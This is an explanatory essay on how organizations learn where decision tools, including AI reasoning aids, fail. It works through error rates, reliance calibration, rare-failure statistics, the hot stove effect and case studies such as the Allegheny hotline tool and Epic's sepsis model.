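# How organizations learn where a decision tool fails

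## What there is to learn about a decision tool

A decision tool is a system that gives advice, alerts or assessments which a person may accept, check or reject. Examples include driver-assistance systems in cars and software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. AI reasoning aids are a newer kind that gather evidence, produce arguments, make forecasts or assess claims. Most run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text.

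Every such tool is wrong some of the time, and people can rely on it too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, describes examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. To avoid both outcomes, an organization that adopts a decision tool needs fairly specific knowledge of it.

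### Error rates and failure modes

An error rate is the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error that happens under recognizable conditions. An AI reasoning aid that misreads one smudged date has made an error, but one that keeps quoting the old threshold whenever a regulation has changed in the past few months has a failure mode. Someone who knows about the failure mode can anticipate the next error.

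In a hypothetical office, 20 analysts each ask an AI reasoning aid 25 questions a week. Most questions are ordinary, but one in ten concerns a recent rule change, and the aid does much worse on those.

| Type of question | Questions a week | Error rate | Wrong answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 4% | 18 |
| Recent rule changes | 50 | 24% | 12 |
| All | 500 | 6% | 30 |

Suppose the office has time to check 50 answers a week, and that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. A manager who knows only the 6% error rate picks answers at random. On average, 45 of her checks go to ordinary questions and 5 to rule changes, and she finds about 3 errors. A manager who knows that the tool fails more often on rule changes uses all 50 checks on them and finds 12. The first manager misses more errors because she uses 45 checks on ordinary answers and leaves 45 answers about rule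 changes unchecked.

Without a fixed budget, the right amount of checking depends on the consequences of an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used simple payoffs in an online game about working with an AI system. A player gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gained nothing for pressing a button to get the right answer another way. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting it makes money on average when 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 16*p*, which means when *p* is below 20%.

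By that formula, an analyst should accept answers to ordinary questions, where the error rate is 4%, and check answers about rule changes, where it is 24%. An analyst who knows only the overall rate of 6% accepts everything, including the answers about rule changes that she should check. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 16 cents to 80, the break-even point falls to about 4.8%. The same analyst then checks everything, including 450 ordinary answers a week that she would do better to accept.

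Knowing the failure mode helps much more in some of these cases than in others. With the 16-cent penalty, the office earns $14.40 a week instead of $14.00, which is hardly worth the effort. With the 80-cent penalty, it earns $2.88 instead of nothing. If the break-even point is below 4% or above 24%, the best policy is the same for every question, and the overall rate is enough to choose it. An office should probably estimate its break-even point before it spends months mapping a tool's failures.

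Some failure modes are also much easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. In their experiment, players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't get good at the task itself and could only learn when to doubt Marvin. After each round, players saw what their decision had earned.

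One player used a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. She first concluded that it failed on small red circles, and then made mistakes on small blue ones. Most of her mistakes came before about round 45. An analyst could make the same kind of mistake by deciding that the aid is bad at pension rules when it is bad at any recently changed rule.

When Marvin erred on only one side of the boundary, even if not every time, the share of players who chose correctly rose over the rounds. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the cases inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to half. Bansal and colleagues hired only 25 online workers for each condition and dropped the worst-performing quarter, so the samples are small and the results probably make players look better than they would otherwise. The result is still discouraging for the office, because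 its aid also errs on both sides, and its error rates of 4% and 24% are much closer together than Marvin's.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is what people feel or say about a tool, while reliance is what they do with its output, such as following, checking or overriding it. Lee and See place both in a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

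*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and reports recent evidence that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. An organization that surveys its staff about trust may therefore not learn whether their reliance is appropriate. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it but have to use it anyway. Trust and reliance can also diverge over weeks of use.

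Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Older work on automation calls roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse. Overreliance gets most of the attention, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and argues that it can do as much harm, since some users hesitate to accept predictions from models that are substantially more accurate than people.

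Calibrated reliance lies between them and means following the tool where it is dependable and checking or overriding it where it is not. Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter definition from earlier work, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and act on the difference. Even the office's best analysts fail that standard, because someone who sensibly accepts every ordinary answer also accepts the 18 wrong ones. The looser standard seems more useful for an organization. Under it, people rely appropriately if their policy fits what anyone could know about the tool in advance, and they accept the remaining 18 errors in exchange for not checking 450 answers.

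Results alone can mislead in the other direction too. An analyst who accepts everything without reading it will be right 94% of the time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that measures based on final outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance, and cites studies of how thoroughly users read, edit or verify the model's output.

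Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's actual capabilities, and functional specificity as the degree to which that trust distinguishes between the system's parts and functions. If an aid is right 94% of the time overall, an analyst who expects that accuracy on every kind of case has excellent calibration on average but no functional specificity. The blind accepter gains that specificity by learning the aid's failure modes.

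### Automation bias and complacency

A person who knows where a tool fails may still not look there. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes in the face of contradictory information. It produces errors of commission, where a person follows wrong directions, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst who copies an outdated threshold from the tool into a memo makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if the tool doesn't mention that a rule has changed and she never checks.

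Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty non-AI accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft.

Automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, occurs when people stop monitoring a tool properly, usually because they have other work and the tool is rarely wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that time, found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It found both problems in novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. These are strong claims, and they predate language models. If they hold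 even partly, neither months of use nor a memo about rule changes will be enough to make users careful.

Language models make the monitoring harder in one respect. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that a general-purpose system can give the false impression that it is competent at everything. The office's aid writes as smoothly about last month's amendment as about a twenty-year-old rule.

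### The loop between belief, use and evidence

Most of what a person knows about a tool comes from using it, and how she uses it depends on what she already believes. Lee and See describe this as a closed loop. Information about the tool forms her beliefs, and her beliefs shape her trust. Trust, together with workload, perceived risk and self-confidence, shapes whether she intends to rely on the tool, and time pressure and other constraints determine whether she acts on that intention. What she then sees of the tool's behaviour depends on how she uses it, and this feeds back into her beliefs.

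Too little or too much trust can keep people from learning how reliable a tool is. People seldom use a tool they distrust, so they get little evidence that might change their minds. They may monitor a tool less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing while they miss occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that a small initial difference in trust can therefore lead one person to rely fully on the tool and another to return to manual work. Consistent with this, trust did not recover fully in one simulated process control experiment they review, even after the automation became more reliable, possibly because operators who had returned to manual control could no longer see how it was performing.

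Chance alone could start this in the office. If all 20 analysts checked every answer in their first week, about four would still find no errors, and those four might well stop checking. From then on, they would take every wrong answer for a right one unless somebody downstream complained. Another analyst might ask about two amended rules on Monday, get two wrong answers and go back to doing everything by hand, so she would gather no more evidence about the tool that week. Neither she nor the four would have learned how the tool handles rule changes.

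What a tool does for people affects how much they can observe about it. An operator can judge an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump, whereas people can observe a system that highlights possible targets on a screen even if they ignore its suggestions. An AI reasoning aid falls between the two, because people can always read its answer but often cannot tell from reading it whether it is correct.

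The loop allows trust to recover. Lee and See report that trust falls after a one-off fault and then returns, while after a permanent fault it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. So a known failure mode can do less damage to trust than an unexplained one. Most of the studies they reviewed used simplified simulations of plants and vehicles in which operators worked with a single system, and trust may change differently in an office that uses a general-purpose aid.

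People can also get evidence about a tool without using it. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on belief, and they distinguish information about what a system has done from information about how it works and what its designers built it for. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust before they had seen how it performed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes a more targeted description, in which developers test a system on particular subgroups of cases and tell users how it performs on them. For example, an analyst could read on her first morning that a tool is "wrong on about a quarter of questions about recent rule changes."

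### Where the knowledge sits

Knowledge about a tool is most obviously held by the person who uses it. Psychologists call a person's simplified picture of how something works a mental model. Here the term means a user's beliefs about what the tool does, how it works and where it fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) summarizes earlier findings that people with more accurate views of an AI system tend to do better in a team with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) stresses that people with limited memory form these models through limited interaction. The models are detailed and quick to apply, but the organization loses them when the user leaves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* treats staff turnover as a danger to organizational memory for this reason.

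Some of the knowledge is shared across a team, often as habits. The analysts may all reread the official text when a question concerns a new rule, or they may know that one colleague is good at spotting the aid's mistakes about tax. Carnegie Mellon University's centre for organizational learning studies knowledge of who knows what, under the name transactive memory. A shared habit can survive a departure because newcomers copy it, but they may not learn the reason for it, and then they cannot tell when it has stopped making sense. Knowing whom to ask is more fragile because it is useless once that colleague leaves.

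An organization can also keep what it learns in records and rules. Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines that guide behaviour, and as keeping those lessons despite turnover. The office might record each failure in writing and require a second analyst to check every answer about a regulation amended in the past year. An organization can also build the wrong lesson into its rules. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's handling of its Patriot missile system with the US Navy's handling of its AEGIS combat system. They find that the Army's practice favoured the automation while the Navy's favoured the human operator, and they link both tendencies to harm.

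A change in the tool reverses the order of safety. Suppose the vendor updates the aid, and it now handles rule changes well but makes mistakes on questions that combine two jurisdictions. Everyone's mental model of the tool is then out of date, and at first nobody notices. An attentive analyst may notice within weeks and adjust. The team's habit of rereading new rules will probably last longer, since each member sees the others still doing it. The written rule will last until somebody repeals it, and until then analysts will spend hours checking questions that no longer need it. Bansal and colleagues report from related work that an update to a more accurate model can even hurt the performance of people and AI together, if the new model errs on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

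## How many uses it takes to meet a rare failure

An analyst in the office asks two or three questions a week about recent rule changes, and the aid gets about a quarter of them wrong. If she checks those answers, she will very probably find an error within five weeks. Rarer failures take much longer to find. Suppose the aid also confuses two agencies that share an abbreviation. If one question in 100 involves either agency, and the aid mixes them up in a tenth of those cases, it gets one answer in 1,000 wrong for this reason.

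### The chance of meeting it at least once

If a failure has probability *p* in each use, the chance of avoiding it in one use is 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent, the chance of avoiding it in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of meeting it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli derive the same formula for a program that receives a stream of inputs.

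When *p* is one in 1,000, an analyst has only a 5% chance of meeting the failure in 50 uses, which is two weeks' work. About 19 of the 20 analysts would therefore see nothing wrong in their first two weeks. Experiments can miss rare failures for the same reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on AI models in which tools failed at random. At the three lowest failure rates, from one in 1,000 down to one in 10,000, none of the 90 batches of 50 trials contained a failure, so the results at those rates don't show how the models react when a tool fails.

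If a tool fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 uses give only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and a 95% chance takes 2,995 uses. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* uses. That is about 300 uses for a failure that occurs once in 100 uses and 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

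One analyst needs 120 weeks to reach 3,000 uses, and the whole office needs 6. These figures assume that people recognize the failure when it happens. If they recognize only one case in five, the rate of noticed failures drops to one in 5,000, and the office needs 15,000 uses. An office can estimate its own share by rechecking a sample of answers.

| Who pools what they see | Uses a week | Weeks if people notice every failure | Weeks if they notice one in five |
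|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 25 | 120 | 600 |
| The office | 500 | 6 | 30 |
| Ten such offices | 5,000 | 0.6 | 3 |

Noticing twice as many failures saves as much time as doubling the number of users, and it is probably cheaper.

The psychologist Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes an automation failure with a rate of 0.1% in the population as one that never happens to the typical user. That is about right for someone who asks one question a week, who has a 5% chance of meeting such a failure in a year, but too strong for an analyst who asks 25 a week, whose chance is about 71%.

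The office's six weeks are also a minimum because analysts may not recognize a failure mode from a single case. Over 3,000 uses, the office can expect three cases of the confusion, with an 86% chance that they fall to three different analysts. Each would see one odd answer and have no reason to suspect a pattern. If it takes three noticed cases to recognize a failure mode, a 95% chance of recognizing it requires about 6.3/*p* uses instead of 3/*p*. The office then needs 13 weeks if its analysts notice every case and 63 if they notice one in five. Both figures assume that the analysts tell each other what they notice.

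The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same from one use to the next. If questions about the two agencies come up only in budget season, six weeks at another time of year may include none. If one analyst handles all of them, she will probably meet the confusion within six weeks, while her 19 colleagues never will. Pooling across offices helps only when the offices ask similar questions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

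### What a failure-free run shows

Suppose the office has put 3,000 questions to the aid, checked every answer, and never seen it confuse the two agencies. If the true rate of confusion were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. In general, after *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

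Safety tests of AI models often find no failures, which is less reassuring than it sounds. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful response to 520 test prompts may still respond harmfully to as many as one prompt in 174. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of getting through StrongREJECT, a widely known set of 313 test prompts, without a failure.

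A rate just below one in 1,000 would still give the office about 25 confused answers in a year of 50 working weeks. The limit also depends on the analysts noticing confused answers. If they would recognize only one in five, their clean run would show only that the rate is below one in 200, which could mean two or three confused answers every week. The limit also holds only for the same mix of questions. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases without a failure for a system that translates plain language into an engineering notation. It concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for the mix of prompts and models tested, and doesn't extend the claim to other inputs.

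Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of a further failure-free period *t* after a failure-free period *t*₀ is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After six weeks without a failure, the office has an even chance of six more. Its chance of going another 50 weeks, about a year, is 6/56, or about 11%.

The same formula shows why testing cannot prove extreme reliability. A system must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of running a billion more. For an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

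Observers usually know something about how a system's designers built it, but Littlewood and Strigini find that a claim of very high reliability would have to rest almost entirely on such prior knowledge. An assessor who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing only if she more or less believed that before she started. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that it may be wiser to avoid needing such reliability. UK nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

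The office needs much less reliability than an aircraft does, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing works for modest goals. The office could also test the tool on old questions instead of waiting for new ones. Butler and Finelli show that if a system receives only one input a month in service but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, even a one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 16 days to test. They add that someone has to check each answer, which usually takes longer than producing it. An AI reasoning aid could probably answer 3,000 old questions in a day, but checking the answers at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

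Each further failure also takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give test data for a command and control system whose engineers repaired a fault after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had raised the average less than fourfold, because frequent faults tend to appear early and leave the rare ones behind. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The office doesn't repair its aid, but it should expect the same slowdown as it learns the common failure modes and only the rare ones remain.

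### The hot stove effect

So far the arithmetic has assumed that people keep using the tool, but those who come to distrust it often stop. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and find out that they were wrong, while those who underrate it stop choosing it, so their mistake lasts. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the idea that people and organizations resist risk and change by nature.

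Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and people quit if they see at least two errors in their first three uses. The chance of exactly two errors is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, because the one right answer can come first, second or third. The chance of three errors is 0.8%. About 10% of users therefore quit, or two people in an office of 20. Those two have seen the tool fail at least two times out of three, while the other 18 keep using it and in time see an error rate near 20%. If all 20 accurately reported the error rate they had seen, the average would be about 25%.

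The share of analysts who quit depends heavily on the tool and the questions. The office's aid is right 94% of the time, so only about 1% of analysts would quit under the same rule. For an analyst whose first three questions all concern recent rule changes, the chance of quitting is about 15%. The people who handle new rules are therefore the most likely to give up on the aid, and the office then loses the uses that would have taught it most about that failure.

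Actual users may react less sharply. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid money to use an AI tool that draws diagrams. Those who had seen it make one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants barely changed their view when an AI recommendation contradicted something they were almost sure of. They were then less likely to adjust their view to the next recommendation, but once the researchers controlled for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the drop was under one percentage point and could have been chance. Small bids and single rounds in an experiment are weak evidence about whether an analyst would give up a tool at work, but these results suggest that people more often cut back than quit.

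Using a tool less after a bad start, without giving it up, is enough to produce the bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner who twice tries an option whose payoffs average zero. She tries it ten more times if the first two payoffs average above zero, and only once more otherwise. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average, because the first two results make up two-thirds of the evidence after a bad start but only one-sixth after a good one. The bias fades as experience accumulates, so it should matter less for a tool that people use every day. An analyst who cuts back from 25 questions a week to 5 still gets 40 more answers in eight weeks, which should outweigh an unlucky first three.

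Colleagues who keep using the tool can bring some people back to it. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) had 585 people choose repeatedly between safe and risky options, alone or in groups of two to eight. Group members could see what others chose but not what they earned. In three of the four tasks a risky option paid better on average, and people who gave more weight to others' choices took it more often. Most groups still did not come to favour it, apparently because others' choices carried only about a tenth of the weight in people's decisions. In the fourth task the risky option was worse, and copying led people to choose it more often. Simulations showed that strongly conformist groups can get stuck on the wrong option.

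*Information sampling, judgment and the environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) shows that an option's popularity corrects low opinions of it when popularity mainly draws back people who dislike it. In loyalty programme data from a large hotel chain, a hotel's popularity mainly affected whether dissatisfied guests returned. The paper also mentions doctors, who find it hard to avoid their hospital's standard treatment even after bad experiences with it. A rule that every memo on certain topics must include the aid's answer would work the same way on analysts who had stopped using it. Colleagues' enthusiasm would not correct those analysts' opinions if it only led people who already like the aid to use it more.

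Denrell and Le Mens (2016) argue that if most of a group comes to dislike an option by chance, nobody is likely to try it again and the opinion stays. If each person has a 10% chance of quitting, it is very unlikely that most of an office of 20 will quit, but most of a team of three will quit about 3% of the time. Both estimates assume that people quit independently, and one bad story told over lunch could put off several at once. If only two analysts quit, the office as a whole loses little, because the other 18 still reach 3,000 uses in under seven weeks. But the two who quit learn nothing from those uses unless somebody tells them.

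### Which failures people can learn by use

If people notice one failure in five, there is a limit to how rare a failure can be for each group to have a 95% chance of noticing it at least once in a year of 50 working weeks.

| Who pools what they see | Uses a year | Rarest failure they will probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 1,250 | about 1 in 80 |
| The office | 25,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
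| Ten such offices | 250,000 | about 1 in 17,000 |

An analyst can learn about the aid's trouble with rule changes on her own, since it spoils about one answer in 40. She probably won't learn that the aid confuses the two agencies, but the office will. Only a pool of offices can expect to notice a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If it takes three noticed cases to see a pattern, the rarest failure that an analyst, an office or a pool can expect to find is about twice as common, and that frequency doubles again if the vendor replaces the model every six months.

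Failures too rare to learn one by one can still do a lot of damage together. If the aid had 100 failure modes that each occurred once in 10,000 uses, they would spoil 1% of its answers, or five a week, but the office would have only about a 39% chance of noticing any particular one in a year. The office would do better to check important answers on any subject than to wait for a list of known failures. Ordinary use is also a slow way to confirm a suspicion. An analyst who suspects that the aid confuses the two agencies can ask it 30 questions about them and have about a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

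## Finding out when the tool was wrong

Asking the aid 30 questions about the two agencies helps only if somebody can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. In an ordinary week the aid gives the office 30 wrong answers. If the analysts notice 6 of them, their noticing rate, the share of the tool's errors that somebody in the organization recognizes, is 20%. The analysts take the other 24 to be right, and each gives an analyst a little more reason to rely on the aid.

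Organizations can discover an error through its consequences, a user's suspicion, a second opinion or a random audit. These methods differ considerably in cost and in which errors they miss.

### Consequences, late and lucky

Some errors show up immediately. If the tool gives an analyst a wrong form number and the filing website rejects it, she learns of the error within seconds and without harm. But no website rejects a memo with an outdated threshold, so immediate consequences reveal only the errors that an outside check blocks.

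Other consequences take months to appear. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers at one US hospital as they evaluated AI tools for reading medical images. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a tool has missed a breast cancer. Even then the evidence can be ambiguous. If a patient never comes back, the diagnosis may have been right, or it may have been wrong and she recovered anyway, or she may have got worse and gone elsewhere. Somebody also has to keep records that connect each outcome to the advice behind it. If a tax authority disputes one of the office's memos a year later, the analysts will by then have asked the aid 25,000 more questions.

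An error may never be discovered if, by luck, it doesn't change the outcome. Suppose an analyst copies an old threshold of 50,000 into a memo when the new one is 40,000, and the client's figure is 30,000. The figure is below both thresholds, so the advice is correct and nobody complains. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, call such events near misses, because chance helped to avert a failure. They asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed.

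In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So an analyst might still say that the aid is wrong 6% of the time but check it less because its errors have caused no harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes when near misses lead people facing hurricanes and storms to complacency and when they lead them to act. Managers have some influence too. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research finding that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

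### What users suspect

Relying on users to suspect wrong answers takes an organization almost no extra work, since they are reading the answers anyway, but it misses many errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten problems together with an AI system's answers, four of which were wrong. On visual puzzles, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 16% to 38% of cases, depending on what else the system showed them. On logic questions from a law school admission test, they did so in 27.5% of cases when they saw only the answer and 47.5% when they also read a language model's explanation.

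Each group had only 20 people, and the differences on the visual puzzles could have been due to chance. The measure would also miss anyone who sensed that an answer was wrong but didn't find the right one. But a system that is wrong 40% of the time gives people far more reason to be suspicious than the office's aid does.

People seem to need a view of their own before they suspect a tool's answer. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 participants answer before they saw the AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant switched to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. An analyst who hasn't heard that a threshold changed has no newer figure to compare with the tool's outdated one, so she is least likely to suspect the tool on the questions where it fails most.

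Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better placed to find out when their tool was wrong. They decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation, and since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the tool marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. A technical fault made database queries return zeros instead of real values, so the tool displayed some wrong scores.

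*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made on 11,802 calls where they had a choice. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical. Workers chose investigation for 66% of the calls marked as mandatory, but for only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose it for almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls in the first group and 15% in the second.

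Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The recalculated score is only what the model would have produced from correct inputs, not the truth about a family. Social workers visit a family only if the hotline sends the call on, so these outcomes don't cover wrongly dismissed calls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still look at the original records and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, though they might equally have trusted those values and stopped looking at the records.

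More recent work suggests that caseworkers may override a tool without having spotted an error. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. These objections apply to correct scores as well as wrong ones. Outside scrutiny has been slow. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a self-published and openly critical investigation, reports that a Pittsburgh-area tool, apparently the same one, has been under a federal disability-discrimination inquiry since 2022, with no public findings.

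### Second opinions and doubtful ground truth

A second analyst who answers the same question independently will catch some errors that the first one accepted. But the office pays for the work twice and learns only that the two disagree. To determine who is wrong, it needs ground truth, the answer against which it judges an output, and often the only ground truth available is a third opinion.

Lebovitz and colleagues studied a hospital that piloted five tools. All five had high published accuracy, but all disappointed in the pilots, where managers compared their output mainly with the judgments of one or two of the hospital's radiologists. One manager called a tool's outlines of brain tumours atrocious because they included half the scalp. But when the managers put their own expert's outline on the screen, they found parts they couldn't defend. They then described quite different ways of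 drawing the same tumour.

They also found that experts had labelled test cases for a breast cancer tool without looking at the patients' earlier images, which radiologists always check in practice. The tool's published accuracy was therefore its rate of agreement with people who had less information than radiologists normally do. Even a perfect tool will appear to be wrong in one case in ten if the experts mislabel one case in ten.

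The managers dealt with the doubt by considering how serious an error would be. They went ahead with a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, because a radiologist would still read every image. They also went ahead with the brain tumour tool, because they thought their existing method of measuring tumours was horrible. They did not reach a decision on the two breast cancer tools, whose errors would have mattered more.

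### The sepsis alert

Choosing a different ground truth can change a tool's measured accuracy a lot. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The test measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

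The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognized. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the official one and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had asked a less useful question.

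In an editorial, Habib (2021) reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. In 1,000 hospital stays, that means roughly 180 alerts, of which about 23 are right, and 47 patients with sepsis who get no alert. Staff can see that most alerts are wrong, but they cannot easily notice the 47 missed patients because there is no alert to check.

Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so the model did worse than chance in at least one of them.

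Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92. The hospitals kept running the old version in the background without showing its scores to staff, and it reached 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

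The new figures also have a weakness, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. It therefore left out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert may also prompt those orders, which could help make the alert look correct. The study found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

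### Override logs and random audits

Many organizations can measure a tool's errors with little extra work because they already keep an override log, which lists the times users rejected the tool's output. The log leaves out errors that users don't notice. If the tool makes 30 errors in 500 answers and the office's analysts notice and log only 6, the log gives an error rate of 1.2% instead of 6%.

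The log can also mislead about where the tool fails. Suppose 5 of the 6 errors are slips in ordinary answers that anyone might spot, and only one concerns a recent rule change.

| Type of question | Answers | Wrong | Noticed | Rate in the log | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 18 | 5 | 1.1% | 4% |
| Recent rule changes | 50 | 12 | 1 | 2% | 24% |
| All | 500 | 30 | 6 | 1.2% | 6% |

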